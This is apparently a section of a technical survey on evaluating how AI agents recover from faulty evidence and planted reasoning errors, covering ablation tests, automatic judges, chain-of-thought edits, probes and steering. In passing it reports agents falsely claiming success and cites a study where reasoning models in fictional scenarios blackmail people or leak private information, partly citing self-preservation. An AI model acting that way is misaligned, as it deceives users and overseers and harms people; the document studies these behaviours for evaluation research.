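Removing one piece of evidence at a time can miss evidence the agent uses when another piece supports the same conclusion. Suppose either the payment page or the old update time is enough to make the agent reject the $210 fare. If only one is removed, the agent still rejects the fare because of the other, even though it uses both. The evaluator should therefore remove each one alone and then both together. If the agent rejects the fare even when nothing contradicts it, its response comes from something else, such as a habit of distrusting low prices.

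Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, tested agents on 43 tasks in which an agent should check certain records before taking one action, such as issuing a refund. When the researchers made a decisive record unavailable, three agents became 37 to 45 percentage points less likely to act, but they still acted in about half of the runs. In 22 of the tasks, the researchers instead changed the record so that it ruled out the action, and the agents became 54.5 to 70.0 points less likely to act. The record clearly influenced the agents, but they often acted without it.

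A further variation shows that caution can have other causes. The record was still missing, but the person making the request now said that someone had checked it and found it satisfactory. The agent using DeepSeek-V4 acted in six of 43 runs, down from 23. The statement supplied no record and, if anything, gave the agent more reason to act, so an evaluator who saw only the agent's restraint could easily credit it to the wrong cause. Lin and colleagues also warn that a trace shows what support was available for an action but cannot establish what the model relied on internally.

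### Giving the agent the evidence

Evaluators can also test an agent that never looked at the evidence by giving it the evidence directly. *DRNOISE* did this with GPT-5.4. When the model had to search a collection with no false summary, it answered 81 of 100 questions correctly. Adding a false summary cut that to 12. *DRNOISE* then gave the model all the relevant records along with the false summary, and the model answered 91 correctly. Evidently it could use the records in most cases, and much of its trouble was in gathering them. While searching, it had always found at least one truthful record, but it had found a complete set in only 16 of the 100 tasks.

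Giving agents evidence can also help in ordinary computer work. A command may skip what the agent asked for and still return a success code. *RECEIPT* (2026) describes software that tells the agent the program's actual state. Across five models, this cut false claims of success from 34 to 9. The agents could respond to the information once they had it, so their earlier false claims were weak evidence that they ignore contradictions.

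A less direct remedy is to require the agent to look at evidence before it answers. *Before Reasoning Can Fail* (Roh and Han, 2026) studied agents that sometimes searched for documents and answered from the short previews without opening any. Blocking answers until the agent had opened a document raised accuracy on those questions by 14.9 to 19.9 points, depending on the question set. Inserting the same text without requiring the agent to open it produced less than half of that gain. The enforced step seems to have helped in some way beyond supplying the text, so an evaluator who wants to measure the effect of evidence needs this kind of comparison.

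### Preventing, revising and repairing

*SSCBench* distinguishes between prevention (avoiding a mistake), revision (taking it back later) and repair (undoing the damage). A single recovery score can hide which of these the agent did.

Among the suppressed updates, agents adopted the fault before the counterevidence arrived in 27 runs, and in 26 of these they had stopped endorsing the false claim by the end. In another 17 runs, agents adopted the fault with the counterevidence already in view, and in 14 of these they still endorsed the claim at the end. This doesn't show that late evidence works better than early evidence, because the 17 runs include only agents that had already disregarded the evidence once. In 40 other runs with early evidence, agents avoided the mistake altogether.

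Late evidence was sometimes less effective. When the item options were wrong, agents adopted the fault before counterevidence arrived in 32 runs and still endorsed it at the end of 20 of them.

An agent can also revise a false claim without anyone repairing the harm. In Run A of the flight example, the agent might read the unchanged reservation and tell the user that the change failed after all. The user would know the truth but would still be on the old flight, and might already have cancelled a hotel because of the first message. Before crediting the agent with a repair, the evaluator has to check the reservation and anything else the false claim affected.

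An agent can change its plan without revising the belief that caused the problem. In 34 of the 95 failures Wang and colleagues studied, the agent responded to trouble in some way, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the agent chose a different next action but kept the belief, so the same loop returned in another form. A sample of failures would mostly exclude responses that worked, so it can't show how often replanning succeeds.

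### How well automatic judges find these events

People can label these events consistently. Three reviewers separately labeled 120 of *SSCBench*'s faulted runs, with a fourth to settle disagreements. Before any discussion, their agreement (kappa) was 0.97 on whether the agent adopted the fault and 0.99 on when the counterevidence arrived relative to first use.

Automatic judges did much worse. The researchers scored them by F1, which combines the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect judge scores 1. A language model that read the trace, the tool descriptions and the airline's or shop's policy scored 0.64 for detecting adoption. It scored 0.82 when it was also given a description of the fault and what would refute it. Even then, it identified the exact step where the agent first relied on the fault in only 49% of the runs where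 an agent had adopted it.

The judge wrongly reported adoption in 16 of 20 runs in which the agent had met a fault and handled it correctly, compared with five of 32 clean runs. It was apparently reacting to the presence of a fault, whatever the agent did about it. An evaluator who relied on this judge would penalise agents that deserve credit for handling faults correctly.

Another method, an adapted version of a diagnostic tool called AgentRx, found 93% of adoptions when counterevidence had arrived before first use and 90% when it had arrived afterwards. It found only 9% when no counterevidence had arrived, because a trace without a contradiction contained little to indicate the adoption. More than half of the adopted suppressed updates had no counterevidence, so using this method could badly distort the comparison between agents that look for evidence and agents that don't.

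An agent's confident wording can also mislead a model that is judging its work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested whether five language models could distinguish successful customer-service runs from runs in which the agent falsely claimed success. Even with the full task specification, none had an AUROC above 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. The models tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had finished the task.

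An evaluator who wants to use an automatic judge should therefore compare the judge's labels with human labels separately for runs with early, late and no counterevidence. For a suppressed update, ordinary software can find each look-up of the reservation, confirm that the record still shows the old flight, and check whether the look-up came before the agent's first message about the change. A person then only needs to judge what that message claimed.

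## Altering the agent's written reasoning

Suppose the booking agent opens the payment page, writes that the $210 fare is out of date because the page shows $340, and looks for a cheaper flight. Although the agent saw the counterevidence before correcting itself and mentioned it, the written sentence may have played no part in the correction. The model might have looked for another flight whatever it wrote. An evaluator can test this by altering the written chain of thought and checking whether the later steps change.

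### The continuation test

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, use a simple form of the test. They take a model's correct, step-by-step written answer to a question, make one step wrong, delete everything after that step and let the model continue. In one example, the original step is that a woman with five apples buys three more and has eight. In the altered step, she buys seven more and has twelve. The model can still see the original question, in which she buys three.

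| Outcome | In the example | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent bypass | The model answers eight and never mentions the change. | The answer did not depend on the altered step. | Whether the model detected the error, solved the problem again or already knew the answer |
| Stated correction | The model points out that the problem says three, then answers eight. | The model registered the conflict. | Whether the statement helped to produce the recovery |
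| Error carried forward | The model answers twelve. | The model did not recover. | Whether it missed the error or noticed it and could not fix it |

The later steps contain the right values, so the experimenter has to remove them. Jia and Mu also avoid asking for the answer in a separate turn, because that would make the model more likely to start again from the question.

With an agent, the evaluator can alter the reasoning and leave the observations alone. Suppose the evaluator changes the booking agent's note about the payment page to $210, while the page in the trace still shows $340. If the agent rejects the stale fare without comment, it may be reading the page directly. That would be a good reason for the recovery, although the written reasoning doesn't show it. The evaluator could test whether the agent is relying on the page by removing it as well.

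Silent bypass can be very common. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the reasoning of four open models. On grade-school maths, three models derived from DeepSeek-R1 reached a wrong conclusion in their reasoning and then gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of runs, but they stated a correction in fewer than 6% of runs. The fourth model, Qwen3-4B, recovered openly in 42.7% of runs.

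Memorization doesn't seem to explain this, because the pattern persisted on unpublished problems. It also persisted when the researchers hid the question, which suggests that the models were not solving the problem again. But if the written reasoning restated the facts of the problem, a model could still have solved it again from those.

### One mechanism or two?

Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) ran an earlier version of the test on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*. They gave the models maths word problems and changed a number in the written reasoning that the answer depended on. Annotators then read each recovery. The researchers called a recovery "faithful" if the model explicitly identified the error and "unfaithful" if it recovered without doing so.

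Their annotation rules were looser than this description. They also counted a recovery as faithful if, without mentioning an error, the model redid the calculation or wrote the right value straight after the wrong one. Some of these recoveries would count as silent bypass in Jia and Mu's scheme.

In one experiment, the planted number was too high by either 1 or 101. The results for one of the four problem sets, ASDiv, were:

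| Model | Faithful, off by 1 | Faithful, off by 101 | Unfaithful, off by 1 | Unfaithful, off by 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 46.9% | 86.0% | 28.5% | 11.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.1% | 1.5% | 61.2% | 84.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.6% | 21.6% | 48.5% | 69.7% |

All three models recovered more often from the large error, but the two kinds of recovery responded differently, so Yee and colleagues conclude that each kind has its own mechanism. They borrow this argument from psychology and neuroscience, where researchers infer that two abilities are separate if the same change affects them differently. They also state that whatever raised one rate lowered the other, but both rates rose for Llama 3.

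A single mechanism could also produce these results. Suppose a model has one internal signal that something is wrong. When the signal is weak, the model carries the error forward. When it is moderate, the model uses the right value without comment, and when it is strong, the model also mentions the error. For GPT-4, the small error would then produce a weak signal in 25% of runs, a moderate one in 28% and a strong one in 47%. The large error would shift these shares to 3%, 11% and 86%. Unfaithful recoveries would fall because many would become faithful. A model that rarely comments, like Claude 3 Opus, would gain mostly unfaithful recoveries.

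When the researchers scrambled ten characters of the earlier text, Claude 3 Opus's total recovery on ASDiv rose from 70.1% to 99.5%, but its faithful recovery fell from 2.5% to 0.5%. A stronger signal alone should not reduce faithful recovery, so this result doesn't fit the simple account. The noise might also have made the model less likely to comment on the error. That would be a change in reporting and wouldn't require a second way of correcting errors.

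The results of prompting the models to notice and fix mistakes support the same conclusion. On ASDiv, the prompt raised Claude 3 Opus's total recovery by only 3.4 points but its faithful recovery by 12.3. Much of the effect was that the model explained corrections it would have made anyway. The experiments therefore show that recovering and explaining the recovery can vary separately, but they don't establish that there are two mechanisms of recovery.

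Another of their experiments gives more direct evidence of why GPT-4 recovered from errors. The model recovered in 95% to 99% of runs when the right value appeared earlier in the text, and in 74% to 79% when it had to redo a calculation. When the wrong value appeared twice, recovery fell to between 26% and 54%. Recovery therefore depended partly on how much the surrounding text supported the right value.

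### Easy and hard tasks

Jia and Mu applied the continuation test to Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, and obtained 21,238 continuations. They altered a step in each chain of thought, either a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. Some alterations changed a number or an arithmetic operation, and others inserted a false claim, a bad analogy or a reversed conclusion.

| Task | Accuracy before any change | Silent bypass | Stated correction | Error carried forward |
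|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The written steps had little effect on the model's answer on easy arithmetic, but the model followed a wrong step much more often on harder tasks. Jia and Mu describe this as a change from "decorative" to "load-bearing" reasoning.

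In the table, the maths problems received number changes and the other tasks received text changes, so the type of change, rather than difficulty, could explain the results. The researchers therefore tested the missing combinations. The model carried the error forward in 6.5% of cases with text changes on grade-school maths, and in 64.5% with number changes on harder, multistep arithmetic.

In a statistical model, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the type of change for 0.8%. These figures understate the importance of the type of change. On the multistep problems, text changes led to errors in 18.6% of cases, 46 percentage points fewer than number changes. The model could not measure this difference because its hardest category contained only number changes.

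The exam questions provide better evidence that difficulty matters, because they all have four options and received the same kinds of change. Gemma carried the error forward in 7.5% of high-school psychology cases and 53.7% of "global facts" cases, although the second figure comes from only 54 continuations.

On tasks near the limit of a model's ability, almost any disturbance might cause a wrong answer. Jia and Mu searched the continuations for the planted words and found more of them when the model had gone wrong, but on the hard reasoning tasks the overlap was tiny whether or not it had. An evaluator therefore needs runs with a harmless change here too, such as a step reworded but still correct.

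The evaluator also has to use test tasks as difficult as those in live use. An agent that ignores planted errors on easy bookings shows that it doesn't need its written reasoning there, but it may still follow a wrong step on a complicated itinerary.

### Where bypass ends and correction begins

In one of Jia and Mu's examples, an altered step contains the claim that "not true" evaluates to true. The model continues its calculation with the correct value, false, and doesn't mention the claim. The model may have rejected the claim or never taken it into account, and the text isn't enough to tell which.

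The researchers used a language model as a judge to label ambiguous cases. To test its reliability, they used four versions of its instructions to have it relabel the 15,336 continuations that had not carried the error forward. The share it labeled silent bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending only on how strictly the instructions defined a correction.

Two people also labelled 500 continuations and agreed on 97.4%. They matched the published three-way labels on only 76.0%. Most of the disagreement came from the 119 continuations published as stated corrections, 86 of which the annotators labelled as bypass. Under its original instructions, the judge counted a silent return to the right value as a correction, so the 36.3% and 21.7% in the table are probably far too high. The strictest definition of correction matched the annotators' labels most closely.

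The share of errors carried forward is more reliable, because it depends on the final answer and did not change with the judge's instructions. But software had misread some answers on the hard reasoning tasks. In a small random sample, the annotators found errors carried forward in 6 of 25 cases on those tasks, compared with 11 in the published labels. They found 4 in 27 on the exam questions and none in 8 on grade-school maths. The share still rises with difficulty, but the true figure for hard reasoning is probably below 40.9%.

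An evaluator should first report the errors the agent carried forward, then count a stated correction only if the text mentions the conflict. The report should also include the judge's exact instructions, because different wording could make an agent that appeared to correct itself honestly appear to bypass errors silently.

### Predicting the outcome without controlling it

Jia and Mu also trained probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. One probe used activations around the altered step to distinguish bypass from the other outcomes with 79.4% accuracy. Always guessing the more common answer would have scored about 67%. Another probe was 86.2% accurate at identifying errors that were carried forward.

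These figures depend on the labels used for training. A three-way probe scored 99.9% with an early set of keyword-based labels, largely because those labels reflected the kind of alteration, and 75.0% with the judge's labels.

The researchers then tried steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to the model's activations while it writes. Across 11,556 continuations, adding the pattern linked to errors didn't change the outcome any more than adding random patterns did. A stronger version that combined eight patterns changed the outcome in 14 of the 57 cases where the model had carried the error forward. The probes had found information that predicts the outcome, but this doesn't establish that the model uses it to recover. In other work, Phan and colleagues could strengthen or weaken error detection by steering, while *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) gained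 at most three points of accuracy.

### Seven disturbances and the role of doubt

Reasoning models are harder to disrupt. Von Recum and colleagues altered the reasoning of nine open models in seven ways. Two of the changes, adding a step from another model and paraphrasing everything so far, kept the reasoning correct. Two added noise, either random characters or a passage from Wikipedia. The other three added a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact or the start of an unrelated chain of thought.

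After each change, the model continued eight times, and the researchers counted it as robust if at least five answers were right. Most models scored close to 100% on most disturbances. The two strongest stayed above 99% after up to five wrong steps in a row.

The researchers kept only problems that all nine models had solved, so each was well within every model's ability. This may explain why their results seem to conflict with Gemma's on hard reasoning, even though some of the problems came from the same collection. Training also matters. When Jia and Mu repeated their test on a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, it carried the error forward in 16.8% of hard reasoning cases, compared with 65.5% for a Llama model of similar size.

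The reasoning models often reacted to a disturbance with phrases such as "wait" or "let me check". About 15% of sentences expressed doubt in undisturbed reasoning. That share jumped after noise or a misleading step, then returned to normal within about five sentences. The share was slightly higher in runs that reached the right answer, so the researchers called doubt an important recovery mechanism.

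In logic problems, adding "Wait" immediately after the disturbance raised robustness by 20.5 points when the disturbance was an unrelated chain of thought near the start. The gain was about one point or less when the disturbance was a wrong step or an invented fact. The models already recovered from most wrong steps, so they had little room to improve there. Still, adding "Wait" most clearly helped distracted models return to their task, which doesn't require them to find a mistake.

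In a broader experiment, *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) inserted statements of uncertainty, written as percentages, into the reasoning of four open models. Across 27,568 continuations, it found that these statements could turn a model away from a wrong path, so expressed doubt can contribute to a recovery. But the models were poor at monitoring their own reasoning, and they fixed fewer than 40% of errors even when shown where the error was. To learn whether a model's doubt responds to errors, an evaluator should compare how often it follows wrong steps with how often it follows correct ones, both written by the same outside writer.

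Such a comparison matters because unfamiliar text can also trigger doubt. When von Recum and colleagues inserted a correct step from another model, one model responded with "wait" and then decided that the step was right. Someone counting doubt phrases would have wrongly concluded that the model had noticed an error.

### Does dependence on style mean the mechanism is shallow?

Paraphrasing did the most consistent harm of all seven disturbances, although it was supposed to leave the content unchanged. It also removed expressions of doubt, leaving them in only about 7% of sentences, and the models expressed doubt at about the same rate as they continued. Seven of the nine models then wrote chains of thought 22% to 62% shorter than before.

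A model that checks its work because the text so far sounds hesitant seems to rely on a shallow mechanism. A confident tone could stop it from checking, whether or not the work is right. For example, a booking agent might inspect the fare only when its own notes sound unsure.

A more favourable explanation is that the paraphrase removed useful instructions. A chain of thought also works as the model's notes, and deleting a line such as "let me check that" may prevent a sound check. The paraphrase also replaced the whole chain up to that point, whereas the other disturbances affected only the latest step, so some of the harm could come from the amount of text altered. The researchers compared 100 paraphrases with the originals to confirm that they kept the content, but a paraphrase that keeps every mathematical claim can still omit the model's plan to verify one.

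The models' abilities mattered more than the text they continued. QwQ-32B, a stronger model, succeeded on 97.1% of problems when it continued the weakest model's disturbed reasoning. The weakest model succeeded on 67.1% when it continued QwQ-32B's reasoning and on 65.3% when it continued its own.

More importantly, the paraphrased reasoning contained no planted error, so the harm from paraphrasing doesn't directly measure recovery. An evaluator could measure it with four sets of runs, testing the original and paraphrased wording with both a correct step and a wrong one. Suppose paraphrasing lowers success from 95% to 90% when the step is correct and from 85% to 60% when it is wrong. Then 20 of the 25 points lost with the wrong step are specific to recovery, since paraphrasing lowers success by 5 points even when the step is correct.

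If recovery depends on the style of the written reasoning, the agent will miss some errors because the style doesn't prompt it to check, even if its checks are sound once they begin. This would happen in live use if, for example, the harness saved space by replacing the agent's earlier reasoning with a confident summary.

### Training on flawed reasoning

If models can lose the habit of checking so easily, training might strengthen it. Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, trained Qwen3-4B on competition maths problems, some of which began with a faulty first step. They rewarded correct final answers and penalised wrong ones. A comparison model had the same training without the faulty steps.

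| Model | Correct on ordinary problems | Correct after a faulty first step |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 31% | 20% |
| Ordinary problems only | 41% | 19% |
| Calculation errors in training | 37% | 21% |
| Reasoning errors in training | 38% | 23% |
| Both kinds of error in training | 41% | 24% |

The researchers describe the gain from 19% to 24% as substantial, but each figure comes from 100 problems. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is

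√(0.24 × 0.76 ÷ 100 + 0.19 × 0.81 ÷ 100) ≈ 5.8 percentage points,

which is larger than the five-point gain. Their suggestion that ordinary training makes a model more vulnerable rests on a difference of one problem. They acknowledge that the error bars overlap and that they need a larger test.

Even a large gain would not show why the model improved. Training rewarded only the final answer, so a model could do equally well by finding the error or by learning to ignore whatever reasoning it inherits. Giving the model correct first steps would help to separate these possibilities, because a model that evaluates each step should use them, while one that ignores inherited reasoning would gain little. The prompt also told the model to correct any errors it noticed, an instruction it may not have in live use.

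An evaluator should ask whether the developer trained the agent on planted errors. If so, a continuation test with similar errors partly measures how well the agent learned that training task.

### The objection that planted steps are unnatural

A model might recover from a planted step because the step looks out of place rather than because it is wrong. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) provides the strongest evidence for this concern. The researchers studied fictional scenarios in which reasoning models sometimes blackmail someone or expose private information. They inserted sentences into the models' reasoning that might discourage this, such as doubts or ethical objections. Some sentences were handwritten or taken from elsewhere, and the model generated the others by continuing from that exact point.

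Sentences the model had produced in context had much larger effects than sentences from outside, whose effects were close to zero on average. For some targets, the model's own sentences eliminated the behaviour. In the blackmail scenario, the handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the next stretch of reasoning in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.4% for the model's own. Macar and colleagues warn that artificial edits can trigger error correction. A planted error might therefore make a model look better at recovery than it is.

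Yee and colleagues checked whether their planted errors resembled natural ones. Of 74 faulty chains of thought that GPT-4 had produced on its own, seven contained calculation errors of the kind they had planted, and the rest had other problems. Phan and colleagues found that silent recovery was rare when the models' reasoning had gone wrong without intervention, although the problems where this happened were also likely to be harder for the models.

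For a more natural test, the evaluator can let the agent continue many times from the same point, collect the wrong steps it writes, and use those as the planted errors. This takes longer and may yield few errors on easy tasks, but the wrong steps will be in the agent's own style.

Jia and Mu reply that models increasingly receive wrong steps they didn't write, for example from tools, retrieved documents or other agents. This is a good defence of the test for those situations, but it doesn't justify treating the results as a measure of how an agent handles its own mistakes.

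### Testing whether the stated reason mattered

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give conditions for written reasoning to explain an answer. Changing a step should be able to change the answer, the answer should depend on the reasoning, and the text should include every important cause. They also ask for sound logic, but less strictly, because a model's actual reasoning can be bad. Silent correction breaks some of these conditions. In one example, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 and later uses the correct value, 13, without explanation. The answer is right, but a reader who followed the written steps would not reach it.

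Even a stated correction needs to be tested. Macar and colleagues remove a sentence from a model's reasoning and let the model continue many times. Models often bring back the removed idea, so the researchers repeat the process and use only the continuations in which it never returns. In the blackmail scenario, statements about self-preservation were easy to eliminate and made almost no difference to the decision. Sentences that set out a plan had more effect.

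For the booking agent, the evaluator could remove the sentence "this fare was last updated yesterday". Suppose the agent rejects the fare in 90% of continuations that contain the sentence. If it still rejects the fare in 88% of continuations where the idea never appears, the sentence made little difference. If the rate falls to 30%, the written observation probably helped cause the correction. Some doubt remains because continuations that never return to the idea may differ in other ways.

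If the effect is small, the agent may still have responded to the timestamp directly, without needing to write about it. The evaluator can check by also removing the timestamp from the tool result. If the agent then accepts the fare, its correction depended on the timestamp, even though the sentence was unnecessary.

Causes the model never mentions can also shape what it writes. Macar and colleagues gave a model misleading hints about exam questions and selected chains of thought that didn't mention the hints. The more of this reasoning they copied into runs without a hint, the more likely the model was to give the hinted answer, and no single sentence accounted for the change. The word "wait" was also 30% less common when the model had received a hint, so an unmentioned influence can reduce the signs of doubt a reader might look for.

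### From small open models to current agents

Most of these experiments used open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, and Jia and Mu used models with at most nine billion. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were larger but are now old. The percentages are therefore poor predictions of how a current agent would behave.

The link with difficulty is more likely to carry over, because it depends on how hard a task is for the particular model. A stronger model should need its written reasoning less on the same task, so silent bypass may become more common. But operators also give stronger agents longer and harder work, where written reasoning may matter again. Nobody can tell from the small models at what point it starts to matter for a current agent, and Jia and Mu did not test any model with 70 billion parameters or more.

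Agent tasks also differ from maths problems, which supply all the information at the start, so a model can always return to the question. An agent receives its evidence during the run, and it may have paid for a flight before it sees anything that contradicts a wrong step. The evaluator should therefore run the continuation test on the agent's own tasks, and alter steps both before and after actions that cannot be undone.

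Altering the model's reasoning requires access to it and permission to edit it, which a developer may not grant. In that case, the evaluator can instead alter notes that the agent keeps in a file, such as its plan or its record of fares. This tests whether the agent checks its notes against the evidence, but it can't show whether the hidden reasoning contributed to the recovery.

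## Reading and altering the model's internal states

When the booking agent rejects a stale fare without writing why, an evaluator can change the timestamp or the payment page to find out which evidence the correction depended on, but not how the model used that evidence. The model may have detected that two prices conflict, or it may only have learned to search again whenever the timestamp is old. Either way, it would pass the same tests until a fault arrived without a timestamp. Examining the model's internal states can help distinguish the two explanations.

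A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Probes use these numbers to predict something, such as whether a fare is stale. Steering adds a fixed pattern, called a direction, to the numbers. Ablation removes part of the model, for example by setting its output to zero, to see what changes.

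These methods can support three claims of increasing strength:

| Claim | For the booking agent | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the error is present. | Its activations differ between stale and current fares. | A probe that works on new cases |
| The agent uses the information. | Weakening that difference makes it accept more stale fares. | A change in recovery that random alterations of the same size don't produce |
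| The same mechanism serves many kinds of error. | The same alteration also affects how it handles missing rows and false success messages. | A change in recovery across several kinds of fault |

The last claim is the most directly relevant to whether an agent will recover from faults it wasn't tested on, because an agent with one general mechanism is more likely to cope with one than an agent with a separate habit for each kind of fault.

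### Signals that predict a wrong answer

Reasoning models often write several intermediate answers before their final one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, cut the reasoning of six open models into stretches that each ended in one of these answers. Another model labelled each answer right or wrong, and the researchers trained probes to predict the label from the reasoning model's activations at the end of the stretch. For an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the probes had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.84 on three sets of maths problems (0.5 is chance) and 0.67 on logic puzzles.

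Probes trained on one of the two easier sets of maths problems worked almost as well on the other, but they scored only 0.56 and 0.63 on logic. The probabilities they produced were even less reliable. On hard competition problems, probabilities from probes trained on the other problem sets were off by 25 to 31 percentage points on average, compared with 10 for a probe trained on the competition problems themselves. An evaluator who sets an alarm threshold on familiar tasks therefore can't assume it will suit unfamiliar ones.

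Zhang and colleagues also stopped the reasoning as soon as a probe assigned a high probability to the current answer being right. This cut token use by up to 24% without lowering accuracy. Without early stopping, the models had evidently kept reasoning after their activations already indicated that the answer was probably right.

A probe can score well by detecting something that merely accompanies errors. For example, hard problems produce more wrong answers, so a probe that measures difficulty will seem to detect mistakes. This concern applies to *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, whose probe used only the first step of a model's reasoning, when the model may not have made a mistake yet. The probe predicted whether the final answer would be wrong with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that saw only the text.

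To control for difficulty, the researchers compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem. For one small model, the probe's average error score was 0.48 on wrong attempts and 0.28 on right ones. For a larger model, the scores barely differed, at 0.50 and 0.45. Each comparison used at most 24 problems.

Probes can detect mistakes in tool use too. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) found that probes on a model's middle layers could detect kinds of tool-calling error missing from their training data. But *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) warns that such probes may rely on irrelevant cues unless the experimenter controls for them. For example, a probe meant to detect outdated fares might only detect old dates. The evaluator could check for this by including tasks where an old date is correct, such as a request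 for last week's prices.

### A diagnosis the agent did not make for itself

Agents sometimes invent details that the user never gave. For example, an agent asked for a flight to Sydney may make up a date and book the flight. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, built a "latent critic" to catch such errors before the tool call runs. The critic is a small set of extra weights that runs alongside the unchanged model. While the agent writes the call, the critic processes the same text, then identifies any unsupported detail, such as the date.

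The researchers tested the critic in two ways. In one, the system blocked the call and told the agent only that it had hallucinated. In the other, it also named the invented detail. The critic detected the hallucination in both, so the comparison measures the value of naming the detail.

| Tasks | Recovery after a general block | Recovery after a specific diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of task | 23.9% | 37.0% |
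| Unfamiliar tools and tasks | 20.0% | 29.3% |

These rates cover only runs in which the critic intervened. The gain on familiar tasks is about four times its standard error, if the published margins are standard errors and the two results are independent. On unfamiliar tasks, the gain of 9.3 points has a standard error of about

√(4.7² + 5.3²) ≈ 7.1 points,

so it could easily be chance.

The agent could tell from the conversation that the user hadn't given a date, but it invented one anyway. It recovered more often when this was pointed out, so some of its failures came from not using information it already had. This doesn't explain every failure, because even with a specific diagnosis the agent didn't recover in 63% of familiar cases.

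It is less clear that the model had already detected that the date was unsupported. The critic was trained on thousands of examples and changes the activations as it runs, so it may have done part of the detection itself. A plain probe on the unchanged model had an AUROC of 0.78 on familiar tasks and 0.62 on unfamiliar ones, while the critic reached 0.97 and 0.93. A separate model that read only the text reached 0.92 and 0.88, so much of the information was available in the text. A researcher could test whether recovery depends on the diagnosis coming from the activations by giving the agent the same diagnosis from the text-only model.

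The 37.0% also describes how the agent will perform in use only if the live system includes the critic.

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports a similar gap with a simpler method. A linear probe on the agent's activations could predict whether a task needed a tool, even when the agent then failed to act accordingly. Writing the opening of the agent's response to match the probe's prediction gave a better balance of accuracy and tool use than prompting alone.

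### Whether the model uses its own signal

Altering a signal is harder than reading it. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) found directions in a model's activations that indicated whether it was reasoning correctly, but steering along them didn't consistently improve its reasoning.

*Hidden Error Awareness* concludes that its error signal is "diagnostic, not causal", but its experiments don't establish this for recovery. In one experiment, the researchers blended activations from a correct attempt into an incorrect one, and a model's accuracy fell from 65% to zero because its output became incoherent. Because the intervention broke the model, the result can't show whether the model was using the signal.

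In another experiment, they subtracted the error direction and checked whether accuracy rose. But if the signal only indicates errors and doesn't cause them, removing it won't prevent them. A more useful test for recovery is whether the model corrects fewer of its errors without the signal.

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) comes closer to that. It had Gemma 3 27B judge its own answers to 1,000 trivia questions. When the researchers obscured the answer, the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones fell from 1.17 to 0.09 on a scale where zero is chance. Restoring only the original activations at a single site brought error detection back. Activity at that site can therefore cause the model to detect an error, which a probe alone could not have shown.

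The timing of a feature's activity is weaker evidence that it causes a correction. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studied models that drifted off topic under steering, then corrected themselves by starting again. In 146 such episodes, certain internal features were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic text as in episodes without a correction. But writing off-topic text into a model's answer was enough to prompt a restart, so the features could be responding to that text without causing the correction. These recoveries also complicate steering experiments, since a model may recover from the steering itself.

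### Directions that raise or lower backtracking

In backtracking, a reasoning model breaks off to revise or recheck its work. To find a direction for it, researchers usually subtract one average from another:

v = average activations around backtracking − average activations elsewhere.

Researchers then steer the model by replacing its activations h with h + αv, where v is the direction and α sets the strength. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) did this with two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On 50 new tasks, adding the direction made the models backtrack more, and subtracting it made them backtrack less.

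Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, asked whether such a direction exists before a model learns to reason at length. They compared a distilled reasoning model with its base model, Llama-3.1-8B. They gave both models the same reasoning and computed a direction for each from its internal states at the tokens shortly before backtracking began.

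The two directions were similar, with a cosine of about 0.74 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model made it write "wait" and "hmm" far more often. Adding either direction to the base model had no such effect. Reasoning training seems to have linked a new behaviour to something the base model already represented.

Nobody knows exactly what the direction represents. It was active in much of the text, and backtracking sometimes happened without it. Ward and colleagues think it is one of several triggers for backtracking. If it represents a conflict in the evidence, that would be a reason to expect the model to handle new errors, because the model would have had that representation before any training on corrections. If it represents something like hesitancy, we can learn little about errors from it.

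They also studied only one reasoning model, which was trained on another model's written reasoning. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) found that such models learn something fundamentally different from models trained by reinforcement learning, so the result may not apply to the latter.

### Backtracking without an error

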